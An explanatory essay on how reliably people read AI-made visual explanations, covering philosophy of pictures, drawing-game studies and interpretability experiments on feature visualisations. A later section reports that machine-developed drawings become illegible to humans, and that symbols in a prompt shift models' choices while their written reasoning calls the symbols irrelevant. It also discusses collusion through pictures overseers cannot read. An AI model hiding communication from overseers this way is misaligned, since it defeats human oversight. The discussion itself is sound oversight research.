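# Whether People Can Reliably Interpret Visual Explanations and Diagrams Made by AI

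## What it takes to read a picture correctly

A visual explanation is a picture from an AI system that is meant to explain something to a person. It may explain something in the world, as when a chatbot draws a diagram of the heart for a student, or the system itself, as when a researcher colours in the parts of a photograph that influenced a program's decision. A picture can show where something is without a paragraph of directions, but whether people interpret it correctly depends on what sort of picture it is.

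Seven kinds are relevant here. Some of the examples below use an imaginary classifier, a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "duck".

- A heatmap is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output: a photograph of a duck on a pond, with the water glowing red.
- A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that researchers compute so as to activate one feature (a pattern inside a network that becomes active for certain inputs) as strongly as possible: a swirl of half-formed beaks and feathers.
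- A counterfactual image is a generated variant of an input, changed just enough to change the model's decision: the same duck on grass, which the classifier now labels "goose".
- A chart plots data: a chatbot's bar chart of monthly rainfall, made from a user's spreadsheet.
- A scientific diagram or infographic shows how something works or fits together: a labelled cross-section of a volcano.
- An intermediate image is a sketch, crop or annotated picture that a model makes or requests while working towards an answer: a street map on which the model traces a route before giving directions.
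- A comic tells a story in panels: a strip in which a chatbot draws itself as a tired robot at a desk.

### Two kinds of rule

A word gets its meaning from a convention, a shared, learned rule that ties a sign to a meaning. Pictures seem to work differently, and the philosopher Greenberg (2022) explains how unusually precisely in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*.

Suppose two people use a dial with five evenly spaced positions, from 0° to 180°, to communicate how many whole gallons of water are in a tank, from zero to four. They could agree that every 45° stands for one gallon. Or they could pair positions with volumes at random, so that 90° means an empty tank, 180° means one gallon, 45° two, 135° three and 0° four. Either system can communicate the volume, but only the regular one lets someone who has learnt the first two positions work out the third.

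The orderly rule takes one line to state, since each dial setting means its angle × 1/45 gallons. The random rule takes five lines, one for each setting. Greenberg calls a rule symbolic when it has a separate clause for each sign and doesn't use the sign's form to work out its meaning. An iconic rule has a single clause for all signs and computes each sign's meaning from its form through a general mathematical relation, which for the dial is multiplication.

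For realistic pictures the relation is geometrical projection. Imagine straight lines running from a viewpoint, through a sheet of glass, to the objects beyond. Each point on the glass takes its mark from whatever its line hits. That is a recipe for making pictures, and Greenberg turns it round into a rule for reading them. A possible scene is a pair, a world *w* and a viewpoint *v* inside it. The pair is compatible with a picture *P* only if, for every coloured point *p* in *P*, the line from *v* through *p* meets an object with the property that *p*'s colour stands for. The content of the picture has to lie inside the set of compatible pairs. (Inside the set, note. Projection rules scenes out, and it doesn't say which of the remaining ones the picture is about.)

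Most real pictures mix the two kinds of rule. In a seating chart, the names are symbols, while their arrangement on the page follows the arrangement of the chairs. Even a plain line drawing relies on a short list, in which black stands for an edge and white for a surface. A heatmap is also mixed. Viewers can see that the red lies over the pond because the overlay and the photograph share a layout, but they have to be told that red means "strongly influenced the output".

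### What the marks leave open

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, describes a picture of an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick. He asks whether it might have looked the same if the man had been sliding downhill in that position, and suggests that a Martian might describe it that way. A climbing man and a sliding man, frozen at the right instant, produce the same projection, so both scenes are compatible with the picture. The picture determines the man's posture, the slope and the angle of the stick, but not his motion.

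People who cite the example tend to leave out the remark's last sentence: "I do not need to explain why we do not describe it so." Nyíri (2006), in *Wittgenstein's philosophy of pictures*, points out that the philosopher Jerry Fodor omitted it in an influential 1975 paraphrase. On Nyíri's reading, the passage grants that people can misinterpret pictures but adds that a great many pictures are unambiguous because they have a settled place in people's lives. This is less reassuring about feature visualisations, which nobody grew up with, than about a picture of a familiar sight such as an old man on a hill.

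In Wittgenstein's second example, someone hears the word "cube", pictures a cube, and then points at a triangular prism. It is easy to invent a method of projection on which the picture fits the prism, even though it seems not to. So the viewer needs a method to get even the layout from the marks, and he suggests that the pull people feel towards the usual method is psychological rather than logical.

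Pictures have trouble showing negation, generality and causes, just as they do motion. A photograph of a kitchen with no visible cat may be meant to show that the cat is gone, but the cat could also be under the table, since a picture leaves open whatever lies behind other objects or outside the frame (Greenberg 2021, *Semantics of Pictorial Space*). Negation therefore needs something from outside the scene, such as the red bar across a cigarette. The sentence "two people are sitting down" doesn't specify a particular posture, but an artist who draws them has to choose one, and the viewer must then guess whether it matters. Causes have no location, so no line from the viewpoint can reach one. A drawing of a boy, a ball and a broken window shows where all three are, but the viewer has to infer that the boy threw the ball.

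The marks in a picture also don't determine what someone is using it to communicate. Wittgenstein observes that a picture of a boxer in a certain stance can tell someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood. Greenberg separates what a picture expresses from what a person uses it to convey. Someone asked about breakfast might reply with a detailed drawing and mean only "toast with butter and jam", although the drawing also shows the shape of the toast and the position of the crumbs. Someone viewing an AI system's picture also has to separate the intended message from the incidental details, often with no idea which is which.

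### Captions, codes and arrows

The usual remedy for an ambiguous picture is to add words. Barthes (1977), in *Rhetoric of the Image*, argues that every image has several possible meanings, that viewers pick some and ignore others, and that societies have developed ways of fixing one meaning. A caption is one of these ways, and he calls its function anchorage. An advertisement for preserves shows a few fruits scattered around a ladder, which could suggest a poor harvest, but the words "as if from your own garden" lead viewers to the more pleasant idea of home-grown fruit. A caption can also simply identify food that is hard to recognize on a plate, such as rice and tuna with mushrooms.

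Barthes was interpreting advertisements and didn't test his claim about "every image" on viewers, so it may be too strong. A surveyor's plan, for example, leaves less room for unintended meanings than an advertisement does. But his argument about captions applies well here. A caption directs viewers to a meaning its writer chose in advance, and it can do so even when the picture doesn't support that meaning. If a chatbot writes "the model focused on the bird" under a heatmap that is red over the water, a trusting viewer may well believe the heatmap shows the model focusing on the bird.

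For the art historian Gombrich (1972), in *The Visual Image*, what a picture means to a viewer depends heavily on that viewer's past experience and knowledge. He named three supports for a correct reading: the code (the conventions the maker used), the caption, and the context in which the viewer meets the picture. His best illustration is a case where all three fail. The Pioneer 10 space probe carried a plaque for any extraterrestrials who might find it, and part of the plaque shows the Sun, the planets and the probe's path from Earth past Jupiter. The designers put an arrowhead on the path. As Gombrich remarked, an arrowhead is a conventional sign, and beings who never had anything like bows and arrows would have no way to know it. They might recover the row of planets from the layout. The direction of travel would be lost on them. (Human readers have their own troubles with arrows in scientific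 diagrams.)

### Is a shortage of convention the problem?

Philosophers disagree about whether pictures rely less on convention than language does. Even if pictures do, it would not follow that people should find them harder to read correctly.

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman argued that depiction is as thoroughly conventional as writing. He rejected the idea that a picture represents a thing by resembling it, and the lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation* set out his objections. Resemblance is symmetrical, so a sitter resembles a portrait exactly as much as the portrait resembles the sitter, yet the sitter does not represent the portrait. Paintings also resemble other paintings more than they resemble castles or dukes. No amount of resemblance is enough to make one thing stand for another, and almost anything can stand for almost anything without it. According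 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*, which symbols come into use depends on what is customary or "entrenched" in a community. On this view, realistic pictures look natural to people for much the same reason that their native language does.

Goodman still needed a way to tell pictures from text, and he used density. In a dense system, there is always a third sign between any two, so the slightest change in a line may change what it means, whereas a wobbly letter A is still an A. This part of his theory has held up less well. Guczalski criticises the notion itself in *The Density of Symbol Systems*. It also fits poorly with digital images, including every picture an AI system produces on a screen, because they have a finite number of pixels and colours yet are plainly pictures.

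The objections to resemblance are good, but they don't apply to projection, which is a one-way transformation from three dimensions to two. Greenberg can therefore accept nearly everything Goodman says about resemblance and still hold that a picture tightly constrains the layout of a scene once the method of projection is fixed. People need a convention to settle on the method, but they don't need a new one for each picture, as they do for each new word. Goodman is still right that someone has to choose the method, though this is a much weaker claim than "pictures are as conventional as writing". Wittgenstein's prism shows what happens when a viewer chooses a different method.

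The projection account also has a limited scope. Greenberg builds it on "mechanical" and "realistic" styles and treats caricature and stylised drawing as a further problem. It therefore fits a heatmap laid over a photograph much better than a comic or an infographic.

Evidence from viewers partly supports both sides. Deregowski (1972), in *Cultural differences in pictorial perception*, describes a test of depth perception that uses a drawing of a hunter, an antelope and an elephant. The artist shows that the elephant is further away by overlapping the objects and by drawing the elephant far too small for its known size. Viewers who use these cues conclude that the hunter is about to spear the antelope, while those who miss them think he is about to spear the elephant. So people can get even spatial layout wrong when a drawing gives them few cues. But Deregowski also thought that complete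 failure to understand pictures probably occurs only in extremely isolated populations. That would be odd if depiction were as arbitrary as vocabulary, because people don't understand most of a language they have never encountered.

A sign system with fewer conventions should, if anything, be easier to read because there is less to learn, which was the orderly dial's whole advantage. But according to Greenberg, an iconic system can express only what its one relation covers. No angle of the dial can mean "the tank is leaking" unless somebody adds a symbol for it.

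Verbal descriptions can be ambiguous too. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) collected ways a description can leave unclear what an image generator should draw. "The man picked up the bat" could call for an animal or a piece of sports equipment. In "a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard", the rider could be the cat, the mouse or both. "Three people holding a large book" may involve one book or three. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that texts and images are both necessarily incomplete, and that they omit different kinds of information. A written description can leave out the texture of a carpet, which a photograph would usually show. An image of a cat can stand for cats in general or for one particular cat, a difference English speakers usually mark by saying "cats" or "that cat".

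People are likely to read a picture correctly when the question is about shape or position. They are likely to misread it when it has to convey something that layout can't show, and either no convention exists for showing it or they haven't learnt the convention. Experiments with drawing games have found that partners who draw for each other repeatedly can develop such conventions, but someone who sees a single heatmap once has no chance to do so.

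### The picture and the reading

A visual explanation informs people as its maker intended only if two conditions hold, and either can fail without the other. The picture must be faithful, which means it correctly shows what it purports to show. The viewer must also read it correctly, which means taking from it the meaning it encodes, whether or not that meaning is true.

In the example of the duck on the pond, the classifier might have answered "duck" because of the water, with almost no influence from the bird. The heatmap would then show the water in red, since red marks what influenced the output. A viewer who reverses the color code would think the water had little influence.

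| The heatmap | The viewer takes red to mean | The viewer concludes that the model used | Is that true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: red over the water | "Influenced the output" (correct) | The water | Yes |
| Faithful: red over the water | "Ignored" (incorrect) | The bird | No |
| Unfaithful: red over the bird | "Influenced the output" (correct) | The bird | No |
| Unfaithful: red over the bird | "Ignored" (incorrect) | The water | Yes, by luck |

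A viewer who correctly reads the unfaithful heatmap still ends up with a false belief, and probably finds it easy to accept because a person would have looked at the bird too. Better instructions would not help that viewer. In the bottom row, the heatmap's error and the viewer's error cancel out, so an experimenter who asked only "What did the model use?" would record a success.

### Measuring a reading

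Experimenters have several ways of finding out how well people read such pictures, and the results can point in different directions.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it is only meaningful when compared with the score expected from guessing. A score of 60 per cent is modest when there are two options but strong when there are ten. One way to adjust for chance is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which gives 0.20 for the two-option test and about 0.56 for the ten-option test. The baseline can also be higher than an even split suggests. If the classifier answers "duck" for 80 per cent of the photographs, a viewer who always predicts "duck" scores 80 per cent without looking at the heatmaps.

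Agreement is how often independent viewers give the same reading. It needs a correction for chance, because two viewers who each answer "yes" nine times out of ten, independently of one another, will match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of pictures. If they actually match on 85 per cent, a common correction called Cohen's kappa, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), is only about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement is useful when no one knows the right answer, as is usual with abstract feature visualisations. But it can be high when the reading is wrong, as when ten people all misread red as "ignored".

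Researchers also ask viewers how sure they are and compare confidence with accuracy. Someone who reports being 85 per cent sure on average and is right 60 per cent of the time is overconfident by 25 points. A viewer who says "60 per cent" every time and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is what a doctor most needs to do when deciding whether to act on a heatmap.

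The most demanding measure is the prediction test, in which viewers see an explanation and then predict what the model will do on a new input. Someone who noticed that the heatmap marked the water in red might predict that the classifier will not label a photograph of a duck on a lawn "duck". A proper test needs a comparison group who saw no heatmap, because people can often guess a model's answer from their own knowledge of ducks.

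A good score here is hard to get without understanding something, but a bad score can have several causes. The heatmap may have been unfaithful to the classifier, or the viewer may have misread it. Or the heatmap may have been faithful and correctly read but not generalise, because the classifier used the water in this photograph and uses the bill in others. To find out which, an experimenter has to paint out the water to see whether the label changes, and separately ask the viewer directly what the red means.

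## How people come to agree on what a drawing means

When two people have no convention for a picture, they can create one by drawing for each other. Psychologists study this with games in which one player sketches something and another tries to identify it. Researchers can also test whether pictures are hard to read when people share few conventions, by counting how often the first drawing succeeds, before the players have agreed on anything.

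### Drawing the same chair eight times

Hawkins, Sano and colleagues had 69 pairs of people play a drawing game in *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning* (2023), a study first described in the preprint *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions* (2021). Both partners saw the same four chairs, which the researchers had picked because they looked alike. One partner drew the chair that the computer had marked. The other watched the strokes appear and clicked on a chair as soon as they felt sure, and then both found out whether the guess was right. Each pair did this eight times for each of four chairs.

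Viewers picked the right chair from the first drawing 76 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. By the eighth drawing they were right 90 per cent of the time, and the average round had shortened from 12.2 seconds to 6.8. The drawings also lost about a fifth of a stroke with each repetition. Some of the improvement came from general practice, since accuracy also rose by 7.1 points on a second set of chairs that the pairs drew only at the start and the end, compared with 14.5 points for the repeated chairs.

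So drawings worked fairly well even before a pair had agreed on any conventions, at least for telling one chair from another. To test whether outsiders could benefit from the conventions the pairs developed, Hawkins and colleagues showed the finished drawings to 223 people who had not played. One group saw a single pair's drawings in their original order. The other saw drawings from ten different pairs, each at the stage of the game where it had first appeared. Over the session, accuracy rose by 15.8 points in the first group and 5.6 points in the second.

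The preprint's description of the pairs' conventions as "increasingly opaque to outside observers" is a little strong, since the second group's accuracy went up (though practice may have hidden some of the difficulty). These outsiders could still read late drawings, but they missed most of the improvement that came from seeing the earlier ones. Even the people who followed one pair throughout were right only 75 per cent of the time overall, compared with 88 per cent for the original partners, who could wait for another stroke when unsure.

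Hawkins and colleagues conclude that resemblance and shared history together determine what a drawing means. Outsiders who had seen one person's drawings improved more than a second group of outsiders, but the groups should have improved equally if only resemblance mattered. Familiarity with that person's style would not explain the difference by itself, because it should also have helped the first group more on the chairs drawn only twice, where both groups improved by similar amounts.

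If a drawing's meaning depended only on convention, a pair could settle on any scribble and would have no reason to keep one part of a chair rather than another. To test this, the researchers ran the game again with 65 new pairs and asked other people to mark which parts of each chair set it apart from its neighbours. A folding chair, for instance, might have an ordinary seat but an unusual backrest and legs. As the drawings of the repeated chairs got sparser, they concentrated more on the distinctive parts. This is the weaker half of the argument, because the resemblance might disappear over more than eight drawings. The study also used only chairs, so the result may not extend to subjects that have no shape for a drawing to resemble.

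### Showing how a machine works

A mechanism is harder to draw than a chair because a cause has no shape or location. In *Visual explanations prioritize functional properties at the expense of visual fidelity* (2023), Huey, Lu and colleagues showed 50 people short videos of six unfamiliar machines built from gears, levers or pulleys. In each machine, some parts turned on a light bulb and other, similar parts did nothing. After each video, participants made a drawing to help a stranger either operate the machine or recognise it.

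Explanations and depictions both took about a minute and about 20 strokes to draw. Of the strokes that showed gears, levers or pulleys, 58 per cent showed the working parts in the explanations, compared with 42 per cent in the depictions. Arrows, motion lines and other symbols made up about a quarter of the strokes in the explanations and 1 per cent in the depictions. In explanations, people also drew the mechanical parts larger, put them further from their true positions, and gave less attention to the frame that held them.

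New groups of viewers then tried to use the drawings:

| Viewers' task | Correct with explanations | Correct with depictions |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the machine from six photographs | 65.4% | 81.5% |
| Say which of two marked parts turns on the light | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Choose whether to pull, push or rotate | 42.5% | 26.1% |

The explanations helped people choose an action and made it harder for them to recognise the machine. They did not help people find the right part, possibly because, as Huey and colleagues suggest, the drawings left out too much of the surroundings. And 42.5 per cent is not a good score when three guesses in nine would be right by luck. (The depictions' score is below that level, perhaps because viewers could also click "I don't know".)

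Individual strokes were also harder to identify in the explanations. When three people labelled each stroke with the help of a colour-coded photograph, all three agreed on 75 per cent of the strokes in the depictions but only 55.5 per cent in the explanations. This fits the idea that pictures become harder to read when they have to convey more than layout.

The results also make it harder to judge whether a picture is faithful, because the answer depends on what the picture is meant to show. A drawing that enlarges a lever can faithfully explain how to turn on the light, but a viewer who takes it for a likeness will get the lever's size wrong. AI systems often don't state whether a diagram is meant as an explanation or a likeness.

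### Networks that learn to draw for each other

Both partners in the chair game were people, so even their private shorthand started from drawings that other people could read. A shorthand developed by machines might not start from readable drawings.

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Learning to Draw*, trained two neural networks to play a similar game. The sender receives a photograph and outputs the end points of 20 straight black lines. The receiver gets the resulting sketch and a set of photographs, scores each photograph, and picks the one with the highest score. Training penalises the pair whenever the right photograph fails to outscore a wrong one by at least one point, and the penalty is the total shortfall across all the wrong photographs. Because the drawing software is differentiable, the training program can calculate how moving any line slightly would change the penalty, and it adjusts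 both networks to reduce it.

That penalty doesn't reward a sketch for looking like anything, so Mihai and Hare tried adding a second one, called a perceptual loss. They ran the sketch and the photograph through a vision network already trained to recognise objects, and penalised differences between its internal responses to the two. When they compared responses from only the network's first or second block of layers, the sketches remained unrecognisable, but using later blocks gave them more structure.

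Six people then took the receiver's place, choosing among ten photographs. Without the perceptual loss, the trained receiver was right every time and the people were right 8.3 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With it, the receiver scored 93.3 per cent and the people 38.3 per cent. People were better at picking a photograph of the right kind of thing, such as any bird when the target was a particular bird, and the perceptual loss raised this score from 15 to 55.6 per cent. Random choices among photographs spread evenly over the dataset's ten classes would score about 19 per cent, so the 15 per cent does not indicate understanding. The pilot was small, but the gap between 100 per cent and 8.3 per cent is too large to be explained by the sample.

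A second group of six people saw the correct answer after each guess, which gave them a chance to learn the machines' code. They reached 13.9 per cent with the sketches made without the perceptual loss, and in the other settings the feedback made no statistically significant difference. They had only 30 games in each setting, so more practice might have helped. The outsiders who followed one pair through the chair game had an advantage over this group because the shorthand they saw had begun as a readable drawing.

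Mihai and Hare trained networks to communicate about photographs of faces through sketches, with a penalty that forced every sketch to look like one particular picture of a dog. The receiving network could still identify the right face, though less reliably. *Children's Picture Interpretation* reports experiments in which both children and adults mostly took a picture that clearly resembled one object to represent that object, even when its maker had intended another. Several people looking at the dog sketches would probably agree confidently that they showed a dog, and wouldn't realize they had missed something, as they would with an unreadable sketch.

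In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (2021), Qiu, Xie and colleagues got their networks to abbreviate drawings, as the human pairs had. The sender adds five strokes at a time, and after each addition the receiver either guesses or waits. Each wait multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 0.85, so the reward is higher if the sender draws the most informative strokes first. Over training, the drawings of rabbits were simplified towards a pair of long ears and those of giraffes towards a neck, even when the giraffe had its head lowered. On familiar images, the receiver was right 98 per cent of the time after about one set of strokes. For kinds of object the networks had never drawn together, they went back to fuller drawings of nearly four sets on average, and accuracy fell to 39 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

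Qiu and colleagues tested whether a newcomer could tell the abbreviated drawings apart by training another vision network to sort them. It sorted the drawings more accurately than the original photographs. But a network that learns to sort drawings is a poor stand-in for a person who has to read one. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), a recent successor, shows how much the two can differ. Kim trained 16 separate groups of networks and tested whether a receiver from one group could read drawings by a sender from another. With handwritten digits and ten options, networks that had trained alone were right 22.9 per cent of the time. Networks from groups of 256 were right 89.8 per cent of the time, close to the 95 per cent they achieved within their own group.

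The reason appears to be resemblance. A sender with many partners can't rely on any one partner's quirks, and the sketches from larger groups were measurably closer to the images they stood for. Yet Kim reports that they still looked highly abstract to people. People may therefore be unable to understand a drawing that any unfamiliar machine can read.

Someone overseeing AI systems may see only the pictures the systems exchange, which would put them in the same position as the outsiders in the chair game, or a worse one. The systems' high success rate is not evidence that the overseer can understand the pictures. Keeping a record of the whole exchange, starting with the first picture, would help if people could read the early pictures, but would help much less if the pictures were never legible.

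### Models trained on human pictures

The networks in these games were small and learnt to communicate almost from scratch, whereas commercial AI models have learnt from enormous numbers of human photographs, diagrams and icons. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, had three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) play drawing games in which a sender had to convey a concept or a three-sentence story to another copy of the same model. The receiver chose from four options, and if it chose wrongly the sender could try again, with up to five attempts in all.

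When the senders could draw freely by writing code that produced a picture, 91.2 per cent of the games succeeded at the first attempt. Seven people shown such drawings identified 79 to 91 per cent of the concepts and all of the stories. The near-total illegibility that Mihai and Hare found therefore does not apply to ordinary drawings by current models, which start from human conventions.

The results were worse when the senders had to compose their message from a fixed library of coloured shapes. Only 47.8 per cent of those games succeeded on the first attempt. When the machine receiver misread the first picture but understood a later one, people read the first picture better than the later one (56.7 per cent against 40 per cent for concepts, and 77.8 against 55.6 for stories). In adapting their pictures to the machine, the models had made them harder for people to understand. This only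 hints at the drift seen in the earlier networks, because there were seven participants and the comparison covered only games in which the first picture failed. The change came from a few rounds of feedback, without retraining. The drift might go further if a developer trained a model's pictures against a machine reader for long enough, as could happen with images a model makes while it reasons.

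The same models also responded to pictures in ways people didn't anticipate. Tartaglini and colleagues gave them a programming problem with two equally good solutions, a recursive one, in which a function calls itself, and an iterative one, which uses a loop. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never chose recursion by default, but always chose it when the prompt included a red heart. People shown the symbols with the strongest effects correctly guessed which solution each one favoured about 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Reading a model's written reasoning would not have helped much either, because in 71.5 per cent of the cases where a symbol shifted Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices, its reasoning dismissed the symbol as irrelevant.

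Tartaglini and colleagues nevertheless think that models are unlikely to collude deliberately through pictures for now. The associations differ between models, and each model seems to have little access to its own. When Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to steer a copy of itself towards recursion, it tended to send spirals, infinity signs and arrows, which make sense to people, rather than the hearts and triangles that worked best.

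The perceptual loss is also hard to apply to pictures of abstract things. It keeps a sketch of a bird legible by comparing it with a photograph of the bird, but there is no photograph of recursion or of the reason a classifier gave its answer. To find out whether people can read pictures of such things, a developer would have to ask people who were not part of the exchange.

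## Pictures of what a vision model's features respond to

To learn whether a duck classifier relies on bills or on ponds, people have to find out what its features respond to, and they often use pictures to do this. A feature exists only inside the network, so nobody can compare a picture of it with the feature itself, as they could compare a drawing of a chair with the chair. Researchers have asked more than 2,000 people to read such pictures and compared their answers with what the networks did.

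### From noise to a picture

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the basic method in *Feature Visualization*. A program starts with an image of random noise, passes it through the network and records how active the chosen feature becomes. It then calculates whether slightly changing each pixel would raise or lower that activity, much as Mihai and Hare's program did for the lines of a sketch. It adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activity, then repeats the process with the new image. For most of the pictures in the article, it did this 2,560 times.

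On its own, this recipe produces an image full of fine, meaningless speckle, which activates the feature strongly but doesn't occur in real life. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why. Part of the explanation seems to be that many networks shrink an image at regular intervals as they process it, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the calculated changes. The program therefore has to favour images that look more natural. It searches for the image *x* that maximises

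*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *a*(*x*) is the feature's activity, *R*(*x*) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The choice of penalty affects what people see. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes speckle but also softens genuine edges. Another method shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Adding a second model that has learnt what photographs look like produces the most realistic pictures, but people then can't be sure whether a beak in the picture comes from the feature or from the second model.

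Even a clean result can look strange. The program often maximises the feature's activity over the whole image, so it may fill the image with half-formed beaks where an artist would draw one duck. It also shows only one extreme case. One of Olah and colleagues' pictures contains eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the feature responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When they made the program produce several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and real photographs confirmed that the feature responded mostly to the texture of fur. (One of the photographs was of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.)

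The recipe failed on larger and more recent networks, where the speckle came back. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, MACO, that avoids this. Any image can be broken down into waves of different widths, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and people recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases.

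In a test of MACO, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to say which copy would activate a unit more. Those who had seen MACO's pictures did better than those who had seen pictures made with the 2017 method. The 2017 pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) use real images that the feature responds to. Their program tries to make a picture that produces a similar spread of activity in several of the network's layers, instead of one that maximises activity. Its pictures are much easier to recognise, though some of the improvement may come from the real images rather than the feature. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation, since a feature that responds to something unnatural may need an unnatural picture.

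Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used experiments and proofs in *Don't trust your eyes* to show that feature visualisations are not guaranteed to reflect how a network processes ordinary images.

### Photographs are easier to read

The simplest alternative to synthesizing an image is to search a collection for the photographs that activate a feature most. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods. Participants saw examples that activated part of a network very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic examples and 92 per cent with photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds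 faster.

Only ten people took part in that experiment, but a second one with 23 people found a larger gap (72 against 91 per cent). People who knew how such networks work did no better than people who didn't. Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to show how networks behave on natural images, which seems fair.

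*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a response. They might do this better than photographs, because a photograph of a dog may also show grass and a lead. People predicted the effect of covering part of an image, and were right 68 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 60 per cent with no examples. Simpler alternatives worked about as well as synthetic images.

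Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that neither larger models nor more training data made features easier to interpret. They collected over 130,000 responses to the two-photograph task from more than 1,900 people, covering nine models. The largest model had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and some models were trained on 400 million images and others on one million. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80 per cent for every model, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

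Even 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least in the whole collection. Scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs, and fell almost to chance with synthetic examples.

### Right answers by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found another problem with the two-photograph task. Participants also see images that barely activate the unit. If those images and one of the two test photographs show corn, a participant can pick the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

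To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so people who relied on them should have scored 50 per cent. Participants scored 60.0 per cent for the model ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials).

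In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, with 83 per cent against 80. The ranking reverses when each score is compared with that model's own baseline, because ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is only 23.

However, the reversal depends on subtracting the baseline, which does not account for ResNet-50 having less room to improve, with only 40 points between its baseline and a perfect score. The usual correction for chance does account for this, and gives nearly equal scores of 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32. The control is convincing evidence that people can score above chance without understanding the unit, and that this inflates some models' scores more than others', but it is weak evidence about which of these two models is easier to interpret.

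### Splitting a network's activity into features

The earlier experiments tested individual neurons, which may be the wrong thing to visualize. Olah and colleagues had already found a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Even a faithful picture of what such a neuron responds to is hard to read, because it has no single subject. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several.

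A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the features again. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out the calculation. The vision model's activity for one patch of an image is a list of numbers, *e*. An encoder turns it into a longer list, *z*:

*z* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*e* − *b*<sub>pre</sub>) + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

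Here *W*<sub>enc</sub> is a table of learnt weights, the two *b* terms are offsets, and σ is a function that can set entries to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from *z*:

*ê* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>pre</sub>

Training adjusts the weights so that *ê* stays close to *e* while *z* has few non-zero entries. Each entry in *z* corresponds to a candidate feature, and its value is how strongly that feature is active in the patch. In Colin and colleagues' study, most of the autoencoders had 7,680 features, with at most 38 active in any one patch.

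Researchers hope that each feature an autoencoder learns stands for one thing, but the training doesn't reward features for making sense to people. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. The autoencoders captured 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in the models' activity. To test whether the features were understandable, they had a language model describe each one from captions of example patches, then use the description to predict the feature's activity in other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity never exceeded 0.43.

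Sixteen people were also given two features, one for branches and one for water. Most named them correctly but found it much harder to predict the features' activity. Their predictions had average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the true values, below the language model's 0.66 and 0.88. Someone who can name a feature may therefore still be poor at predicting when it will be active.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

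Colin and colleagues' main study, from May 2026, tested both abilities on six vision transformers, models that cut an image into patches and process the patches together. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learnt from labelled images (supervised training). The other four were foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to particular tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learnt from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

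The researchers chose 559 photographs of different kinds of things and, for each model, took the three features that most influenced its classification of each photograph. Using the same photographs for every model made the features roughly comparable across models. Some features came up more than once, so the number of distinct features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

Participants saw each feature as a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and nine heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. The study can't show how much the synthetic image contributed, since everyone saw all three kinds of image together. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

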